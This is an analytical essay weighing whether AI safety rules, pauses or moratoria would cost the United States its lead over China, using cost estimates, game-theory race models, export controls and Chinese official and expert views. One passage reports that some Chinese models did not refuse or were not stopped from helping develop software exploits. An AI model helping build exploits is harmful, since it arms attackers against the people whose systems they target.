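Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety laws in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He thought training OpenAI's next big model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth at most. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff time and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for a later round of laws requiring independent audits and location checks on chips.

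Alexander then put American computing power at ten times China's. If rules raise the cost of training by 2 percent, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times bigger than China's best can train one about 9.8 times bigger. He treated a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, as the scaling laws suggest, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by three to six days.

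This is a blogger's rough estimate, and some of its inputs are guesses. It also converts delay into a financial cost, although a company with plenty of money can still be short of time. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. If the rules added 10 percent to the cost of training, the same arithmetic would give a loss of two to four weeks. Alexander thinks other AI laws could do more damage. He cites Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which would have required schools, hospitals and small businesses to carry out yearly assessments of the AI they used. China hopes to win by putting AI to use, and a law like that discourages American organizations from doing the same.

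### Thirty days, or a year

A rule that requires approval before release directly causes delay. The order Trump signed in June created a voluntary government test 30 days before release, down from 90 in the first draft. If Congress made a 30-day test compulsory and China did nothing to match it, American releases could be delayed by up to 30 days relative to Chinese ones.

The effect of a month-long safety test before each release would depend on what the developer did during the test. If it kept training its next model, its lead in the laboratory would not change. Its lead on the market would shrink by one month in total, because every model would reach customers a month late and the delays would not add up. If it stopped all development during each test, its laboratory lead would shrink by a month every time, so a company that released four models a year would lose four months a year.

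The same calculation applies to a slowdown. If a rule cuts American speed by a fraction *s* for *T* months and China's speed doesn't change, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* − *sT*. Working at half speed for a year shortens the lead by six months, and stopping completely for a year shortens it by twelve.

| Rule, with China unaffected | 4-month lead becomes | 7-month lead becomes | 12-month lead becomes |
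|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test, development continues | 4 in the laboratory, 3 on the market | 7 and 6 | 12 and 11 |
| 30-day test, development stops, once | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| The same, four times in a year | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Half speed for a year | China ahead by 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Full stop for a year | China ahead by 8 | China ahead by 5 | Level |

On these numbers, the China objection is weak against a 30-day test as long as developers can keep working during it, and officials have no obvious reason to stop them. The objection is somewhat stronger against a rule that also bars the company from using the finished model internally. CFR notes that American firms use AI to speed up the development of their next models, so they would lose some progress as well as sales. The FRONTIER Act would allow such a ban only in an emergency.

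The objection becomes serious when a rule limits development itself for many months. If the United States has a seven-month lead, China would catch up after 14 months of American development at half speed, or after seven months of a full stop. A one-year American moratorium that China ignored would probably end the lead. Even the lead Trump estimates would be only just long enough to cover that year.

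The table probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would slow down too if the Americans did. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. Nobody has measured how much of China's speed depends on American models, so it would be rash to count on this effect to preserve the US lead through a long moratorium.

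### China regulated first and caught up anyway

Matt Sheehan points out that China has had the most burdensome AI rules in the world for several years, and that its companies largely caught up during that time.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how China introduced its rules in stages. In 2021 the government regulated recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. The rule required companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and created a registry where they had to report how they trained their algorithms and on what data. A 2022 rule on deepfakes and other synthetic media required labels on misleading content and required users to give their real names. The government completed that rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

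In April 2023 China's internet regulator drafted a rule for chatbots and other generative AI. It would have required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. The final version that July was milder, but companies still had to screen their training data, and register and test public models before release. The tests covered thousands of questions on subjects such as subversion of the state and age discrimination, and the pass mark was 90 percent.

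At first this slowed Chinese companies down. Some waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, according to Sheehan. China's best models were already far behind the American ones in mid-2023, and the gap looked likely to grow. Then companies began getting through the system faster. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that they filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

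Sheehan concludes only that regulation and competitiveness can coexist, not that regulation helped. He attributes most of China's catch-up to capital, researchers and computing power. He also credits the way Beijing regulates, with narrow rules that it revises often and officials who have learned about the technology by meeting companies regularly.

His argument rebuts the claim that a heavy approval process must make a country uncompetitive, but it shows little beyond that. China might have caught up sooner without the rules, and there is no comparable case to check this against. China was also behind, so it could copy methods that the leader had to discover. American chip controls did little at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

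The paper Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer includes evidence that is more awkward for his argument. After ChatGPT, Chinese leaders saw that they had fallen behind and loosened controls so that companies could catch up. Scholars and companies such as Baidu lobbied against the strict draft rules of 2023, and the government gave way on many points. Chinese officials evidently believed that the stricter version would hold their industry back. Chinese companies caught up under the softened rules, which were still far heavier than anything in Trump's order.

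The Chinese rules mostly control the content that models produce for the public. They set no limit on how capable a model may be or how much compute a company may use to train it, and a developer can keep training while it waits for approval. China's experience is therefore reasonable evidence about requiring approval before release, and it agrees with the arithmetic above. It provides almost no evidence about a slowdown or a moratorium, because China has never tried either.

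### Can export controls pay for caution?

If a safety rule shortens the lead, a government can try to lengthen it, mainly through export controls. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut the ratio to 10, and open sales of advanced chips would cut it to about 2. By his own conversion of computing power into time, a lasting fall from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months, while he expects safety rules to shorten it by days. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also want to sell China the chips.

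The administration has both loosened and tightened limits on China's access to chips. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on rented computing. Until then, Chinese developers who could not buy restricted chips had been able to rent time on them in data centers abroad.

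Congress may go further in the annual defense bill. Lawmakers have circulated language from four bills on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support putting chip restrictions in the final bill.

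The rental rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. In September, the software organisation Mozilla estimated that China was three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies also block distillation, though it doesn't explain how it reached that figure. Epoch separately measured a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If the lead did grow by three months, that would offset the delay from three 30-day tests with all development stopped, or from six months of development at half speed.

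The usual objection is that controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and there is some evidence for this. DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and is rewriting its software to suit them. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, says Chinese companies are building alternatives and getting more out of the hardware they have. He says this casts doubt on whether American supremacy will last.

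Alexander replies that China wants to make its own chips whatever America does, and that it would use any American chips it could buy while continuing to develop its own. He also rejects the idea that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient, because people who believe this never suggest imposing the same scarcity on American companies to help them. Sheehan disagrees with this second point and says that leading Chinese models have become more efficient than their American rivals.

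For now the hardware gap is very wide. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, can perform up to 2 quadrillion calculations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform up to 50 quadrillion when it runs a finished model. Alexander expects China's effort to take a decade or more to pay off. If he is right, controls can lengthen the lead for some years even if they also speed up Chinese chipmaking. The United States would then sacrifice less if it adopted rules that depend on a comfortable lead early.

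### Losing customers to cheap Chinese models

American companies could stay ahead technically and still lose business, because Chinese open-weight models are often much cheaper. On the Artificial Analysis index in use in August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Huxiu reports that the Center for a New American Security found Chinese models on OpenRouter priced up to 17 times lower than comparable American ones.

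Chinese models have a smaller price advantage over cheap American models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Some of the Chinese price advantage may not last. Lea thinks China's AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models.

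Disclosure and audit rules would hardly affect this contest. A company that charges three times as much as its rival won't lose many more customers if its training costs rise by 1 or 2 percent. A 30-day wait would matter more, since a customer who settles for a Chinese model in the meantime may stay with it. Losing those customers would leave less money for training, but American companies have far more capital than Chinese ones, so a month's delay is unlikely to shrink the technical lead quickly.

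If a law made American models refuse to help develop exploits, some customers with legitimate security jobs would switch to Chinese models, and so would criminals. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

An American rule can achieve only a limited amount on its own. By AISI's figures, if a company holds back a model with dangerous hacking skills, people can download a similar one four to seven months later. Software companies can use those months to fix the flaws that the model finds. Chinese developers sometimes extend the delay themselves, as Zhipu did when it postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks.

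## Does the logic of a race make restraint irrational?

A one-year US moratorium would probably end the country's lead in AI if China ignored it. Many people conclude that each country must keep going whatever the other does, even if both would be safer if they stopped. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test that conclusion. The test matters for a coordinated slowdown or a moratorium, but much less for disclosure and audit rules, which take so little time that they barely slow a country down.

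It also matters only for the race to superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who call restraint irrational usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him. So they betray each other, and both spend longer in prison than if they had both kept quiet.

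In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who tries for it alone gets nothing. Each therefore does best by doing the same as the other. Neither is tempted to cheat, but they may still settle for hares because they don't trust each other.

Which game the United States and China are playing depends on how dangerous they think racing is. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Each country can race or hold back. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a safe win by the rival is worth *r*, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets 0.8, because they avoid the danger but give up or postpone some of the benefits. A country that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability *q* and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *p* and each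 has an equal chance of winning. The average payoffs are:

- racing alone: 1 − *q*
- holding back while the rival races: *r*(1 − *q*)
- both racing: (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)/2

| Beliefs | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.14 | Stag hunt |
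| *r* = 0.6, *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.42 | Restraint always best |

When *q* is 10 percent, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.8 if the rival holds back, and 0.36 instead of 0.18 if the rival races. So both countries race, and each ends up with less than half of what it would have got if both had held back.

If *q* rises to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt. Racing while the other country holds back is now worth only 0.7, so neither country wants to do it, but racing is still better if the other country races. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 69 percent likely to do the same.

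Now suppose both countries think a two-way race has a 70 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a safe win by the rival would be tolerable. Each should then hold back even if the other races, because joining would mostly add to the danger and would lower its own payoff from 0.42 to 0.24.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk *q* exceeds 20 percent, which is 1 minus the value of joint restraint (0.8). If joint restraint were worth 0.95, the threshold would be 5 percent.

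A treaty can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing brought a penalty worth more than 0.1, neither country would gain by breaking an agreement that the other was keeping. A penalty above 0.18 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. The dilemma is therefore an argument against unilateral restraint and unenforced promises, but not against a binding treaty, as long as each side can find out whether the other is cheating.

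### Why racers cut corners

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

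The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more, and more careful when μ is high, meaning that skill matters a lot compared with lowering safety.

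With μ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is well ahead can be careful, but one with a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. When all skills are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it falls to zero as the lead disappears. The order of the last two columns can reverse when both μ and *e* are low, but complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

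This seems to be an argument against inspections and disclosure, through which rivals learn about each other, but it assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a country's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its performance advantage and *m* is how decisive that advantage is. A country with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

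In the model that includes luck, when *m* is high, making every country's abilities public is more dangerous than letting each country know only its own. At lower values of *m* it is safer, because countries that discover a large gap in their abilities compete less. A country can also learn from an inspection whether its rival is racing at all, which neither model covers.

The Manhattan Project, America's wartime program to build an atomic bomb, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. The physicist Edward Teller, who worked on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the work went ahead partly because the Americans did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he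 had known the Germans would fail.

### Desperate laggards

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, in which two rivals gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a rival can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both rivals. A rival that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk.

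Making a technology safer can raise the total risk in this model, because the rivals then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In one numerical example, they deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and the race as a whole becomes safer. Past a certain point, though, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

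In the model, a rival that is behind becomes dangerous when it is a bitter enemy with a fair chance of winning, because it will gamble on technology that it doesn't yet understand. In that case, the shared risk falls if the rival catches up. A rival with no hope of winning gives up, and one that could live with losing waits until it catches up.

This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead gives America time to make its systems safe, because the same lead could push China into taking risks. Export controls that widen the lead could make Chinese developers either give up or take those risks, depending on how badly they want to win and how good their chances are. A gap of six to eight months looks small enough for them to keep hoping to win, but the model has no way to convert knowledge levels into months.

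### When a pause is in a country's own interest

In Armstrong's model, losing to a bitter enemy is as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each side by *C*.

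The state with more capability is more likely to win, but racing adds speed. The size of this boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the racer's safety level of 0.85 and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

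If its rival races, the state should still pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

For two equally capable states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls "Trust". If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint will succeed. Reducing the winner's advantage lowers them too.

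The results for unequal states bear directly on the China objection because they show that pausing can be rational even when the rival races. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent, but it is still the leader's best choice because racing would make its victory too dangerous.

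The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result, because a state that pauses in the model chooses maximum safety and can still go on to win. The result supports putting safety ahead of speed for a time, but it has little bearing on a permanent ban. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to check the model's inputs, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

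Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, a shift that would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety institutes that several governments set up. This evidence is weak for the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because Trump has revoked Biden's order and American polls don't measure how Chinese leaders see the risk.

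### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states are in a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' summary of the argument, racing maximizes the danger of both great-power war and loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. If the argument is right, governments need assurance about each other's intentions more than they need speed.

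Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race. The United States might lose it, a war might break out, or humanity might lose control of the AI that the race produces.

The belief that makes racing attractive also creates a danger of war. If superintelligence would give one country lasting dominance, its rival has a reason to attack before that happens. States that feared such a shift in power have gone to war before. But Rendall and colleagues also note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also increase the chance of a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or encourage a country that is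 losing ground to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

Unlike past arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology. This could happen if developers fail at alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend. They can build powerful AI faster and more easily if they ignore alignment, so a race leaves less time and money for that work. Secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues take several of these points from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI*, which also challenges the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. For example, spies might steal the winner's methods and make its advantage short-lived.

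Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race first and then impose safety rules also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack from China, and then to intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

Rendall and colleagues would rather have governments share solutions to the alignment problem, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more formal exchange, in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side would keep such a pact out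 of self-interest. But sharing safety methods may have a drawback, because in Stafford's model of the race, rivals sometimes deploy technology earlier when it is safer.

### What supporters of racing can reply

Supporters of racing can argue that catastrophe is too unlikely to matter much. In the illustration, a risk of 5 percent from racing alone brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The results of Roussel's model also depend on the level of risk, because a racer in it gains speed only by taking risks. If racing gave equal rivals the same boost at a risk of 1 percent instead of 15, the first threshold for *C* would jump from 1.6 to about 38. Someone who thinks human extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a geopolitical contest would still favor a joint pause, but someone with a milder catastrophe in mind might not.

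Rendall and colleagues answer that the stakes make it foolish to ignore even an improbable danger. They acknowledge serious skeptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea of runaway improvement in AI. Their answer is a persuasive reason for precautions, but it doesn't establish that one country should stop while another continues, because a country has to weigh a small risk from racing against whatever harm a rival's victory would do.

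Another reply is that a small lead may be decisive. If AI systems can rapidly build better ones, a country a few months ahead could become impossible to catch. In the illustration this would push *r* toward zero, and a country that gets nothing from a rival's win should always race if the rival is racing. Mutual restraint can still be rational, because with *r* at 0, *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.3 the payoffs still form a stag hunt, but each country now needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the other will hold back. A decisive lead therefore makes a unilateral moratorium much harder to defend and a joint one somewhat harder. Experts disagree about how decisive a lead would be. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

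A rival may also think the risk is lower. Suppose the United States thinks *q* is 30 percent and China thinks it is 10 percent, with the other numbers the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. China will race whatever the United States does. Knowing this, the United States will race too, because it would get 0.36 by racing and only 0.14 by holding back alone. The more optimistic country's belief decides the outcome for both. Rendall and colleagues call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A treaty penalty could change China's choice, but China would first have to accept a treaty it saw little need for.

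This is a strong argument against a unilateral moratorium unless the United States thinks the danger is extreme. It also gives governments a reason to share evidence about risk, since an American official who persuades a Chinese counterpart that *q* is 30 percent changes China's incentives. Publishing the results of American safety tests could therefore make a slowdown more likely.

The last reply is that many players are harder to coordinate than two. In the two-country stag hunt, a country needs to be 69 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. If a single racer is enough to undo everyone else's restraint, the country needs to be that confident that all its rivals will hold back. With four rivals deciding independently, it would need to be 91 percent confident in each of them. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Most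 of them could not compete at the frontier today, and Roussel and colleagues justify using just two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. But better algorithms could eventually let many more groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so an agreement between two governments might be enough at first and fail later.

Governments also don't fully control these choices. American companies race each other as well as China, and a president who faces an election may give little weight to a danger ten years away.

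### The missing numbers

In the models, a self-interested state would hold back under some plausible conditions, which refutes the claim that racing is always the rational choice. The models cannot establish that those conditions hold now, because the inputs that determine their results are mostly guesses.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. These are opinions about AI in general, and they don't distinguish between a single careful developer, one country racing alone and two countries racing each other. The difference between *p* and *q* affects whether a country should join a race that has already begun, but nobody has measured how much risk a second racer adds.

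The value of *r* depends on what China would do with superintelligence and how long its advantage would last. An American who expects permanent subservience and one who expects a loss of market share will choose values at opposite ends of the scale, and no experiment can settle their disagreement in advance. How decisive a lead would be is just as uncertain. Benchmarks can show that one model is eight months behind another, but not whether eight months would matter after AI begins to improve itself.

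Stafford's model lets rivals choose again in each period, but the payoff illustration and Roussel's model treat the decision as a single choice between two options. Real governments can slow down a little, watch what happens and speed up again. If the United States had a seven-month lead and could detect Chinese cheating within a month, trusting China would put about one month of the lead at risk, whereas in the illustration a country that trusts wrongly loses the whole race. Restraint in small, reversible steps therefore requires much less trust than the payoff tables imply. It still requires some, and how much the United States can reasonably have depends on what China's leaders believe about the danger.

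## Would China accept limits on advanced AI?

Opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would refuse to limit advanced AI, and so do many of the people who talk to Thompson about AI safety. This assumption matters only for a coordinated slowdown or a moratorium, since the United States can adopt disclosure and audit rules without China's agreement.

### The reaction to Amodei's essay

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Some Chinese newspapers reported this, but the government made no statement. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the Foreign Ministry responded within two days. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The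 Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI.

Besides a slowdown, Amodei had called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he had warned against a Chinese lead. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examined which of these positions China was objecting to. It draws on the ministry's statements, editorials in the Global Times and China Daily, coverage in the Chinese technology and business press, and conversations with people who work on AI policy in China.

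The editorials attacked what Amodei and other Americans say about China, and accused American companies of smearing the country to justify export controls, runaway spending and rules that shut out smaller American competitors. They barely discussed the pace of development. Sheehan and Zhuang think this was predictable, because if someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will always respond to the attack.

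Much of the business press simply reported which executives supported a slowdown and what the different camps believed. Many of the Chinese skeptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential members of the policy community said privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier models and interested in a slower pace as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the Chinese technology and policy world, much like its American counterpart, is skeptical of a slowdown but has not rejected it. They add that the Chinese side is "in no way embracing pacing".

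The government was silent in June and July and attacked the idea only after someone attached export controls to it, which fits their reading. But Amodei's essay also attracted far more attention everywhere, so the ministry may have had no reason to comment earlier. The private conversations are harder to weigh, because Sheehan and Zhuang don't name these people, and Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than those who don't.

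The experts quoted in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) were openly hostile. They said that Amodei and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposes a moratorium, both want to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. A state newspaper chose these experts, so their comments reflect the official line more than expert opinion. Even so, they object to American motives, and one of them, Zhou Mi, asked for more coordination between major economies.

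### How worried is China?

Xi Jinping has said publicly that AI might escape human control. At the World AI Forum in 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI collected the most encouraging Chinese statements it could find, so the memo is not a representative sample. The quotations still show that it is acceptable to voice this fear at the top of the Party, which helps explain how the journal *Qiushi* could warn in November of a threat to human survival.

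In the week after Amodei's essay, China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework, which lists the risks of AI and gives directions for dealing with them. According to a Guardian article summarised by the Greek site Enikos in *Κίνα: Γιατί αρνείται να πατήσει «φρένο» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the new risks listed include autonomous agents, the hacking abilities of the strongest models and, as a hypothetical, AI that can improve itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume.

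But naming a risk doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Chinese law doesn't yet require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to a New York Times report summarised in United Daily News' *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑*. Between June 2025 and May 2026, only five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety test results, by Concordia's count.

Many people in China also find it hard to believe that a computer program could overpower the Communist Party. The Party locked down whole cities during the pandemic, and the technology writer Afra Wang asked the New York Times how anyone could persuade it to fear an AI inside a computer. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* reports, from the same article, that the authorities could just cut the power. Cai Jie, an AI safety researcher at Tsinghua University, said the Chinese industry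 often ignores such debates because it thinks AI is still at a very early stage.

The threats that do worry Chinese officials often come from America. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that unnamed nations could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and attack China's critical infrastructure. He cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Chan says that Beijing took notice in April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. This fear could lead China to support limits on American models, but it also gives China a good reason to catch up with them.

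Chinese scientists disagree publicly about whether AI safety or development should come first. In February 2026 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for safety first in an interview that state media headlined "Better slow than sorry". China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts with a note that the views weren't necessarily the paper's own. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that China shouldn't restrict it because of one fear or another. But according to Sia's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of his speech, he would accept limits on systems that might exceed the bounds of their design or change their own goals. American advocates of a slowdown worry about the same systems, so even Gao's position leaves room for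 negotiation.

### A proposal from a security ministry think tank

Just after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, Liu Chong made the most specific Chinese proposal, which was that the two countries should first agree on a common vocabulary for AI risks. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal, and the Korean agency Newspim summarised it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

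Liu wants the two countries to agree on answers to questions such as these:

- How independently can an AI system act before it becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of behavior by a model count as a security incident?
- As the risk grows, when should developers slow down or stop training?

He doubts that governments can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so quickly, and prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy. He wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if competition worsens. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed.

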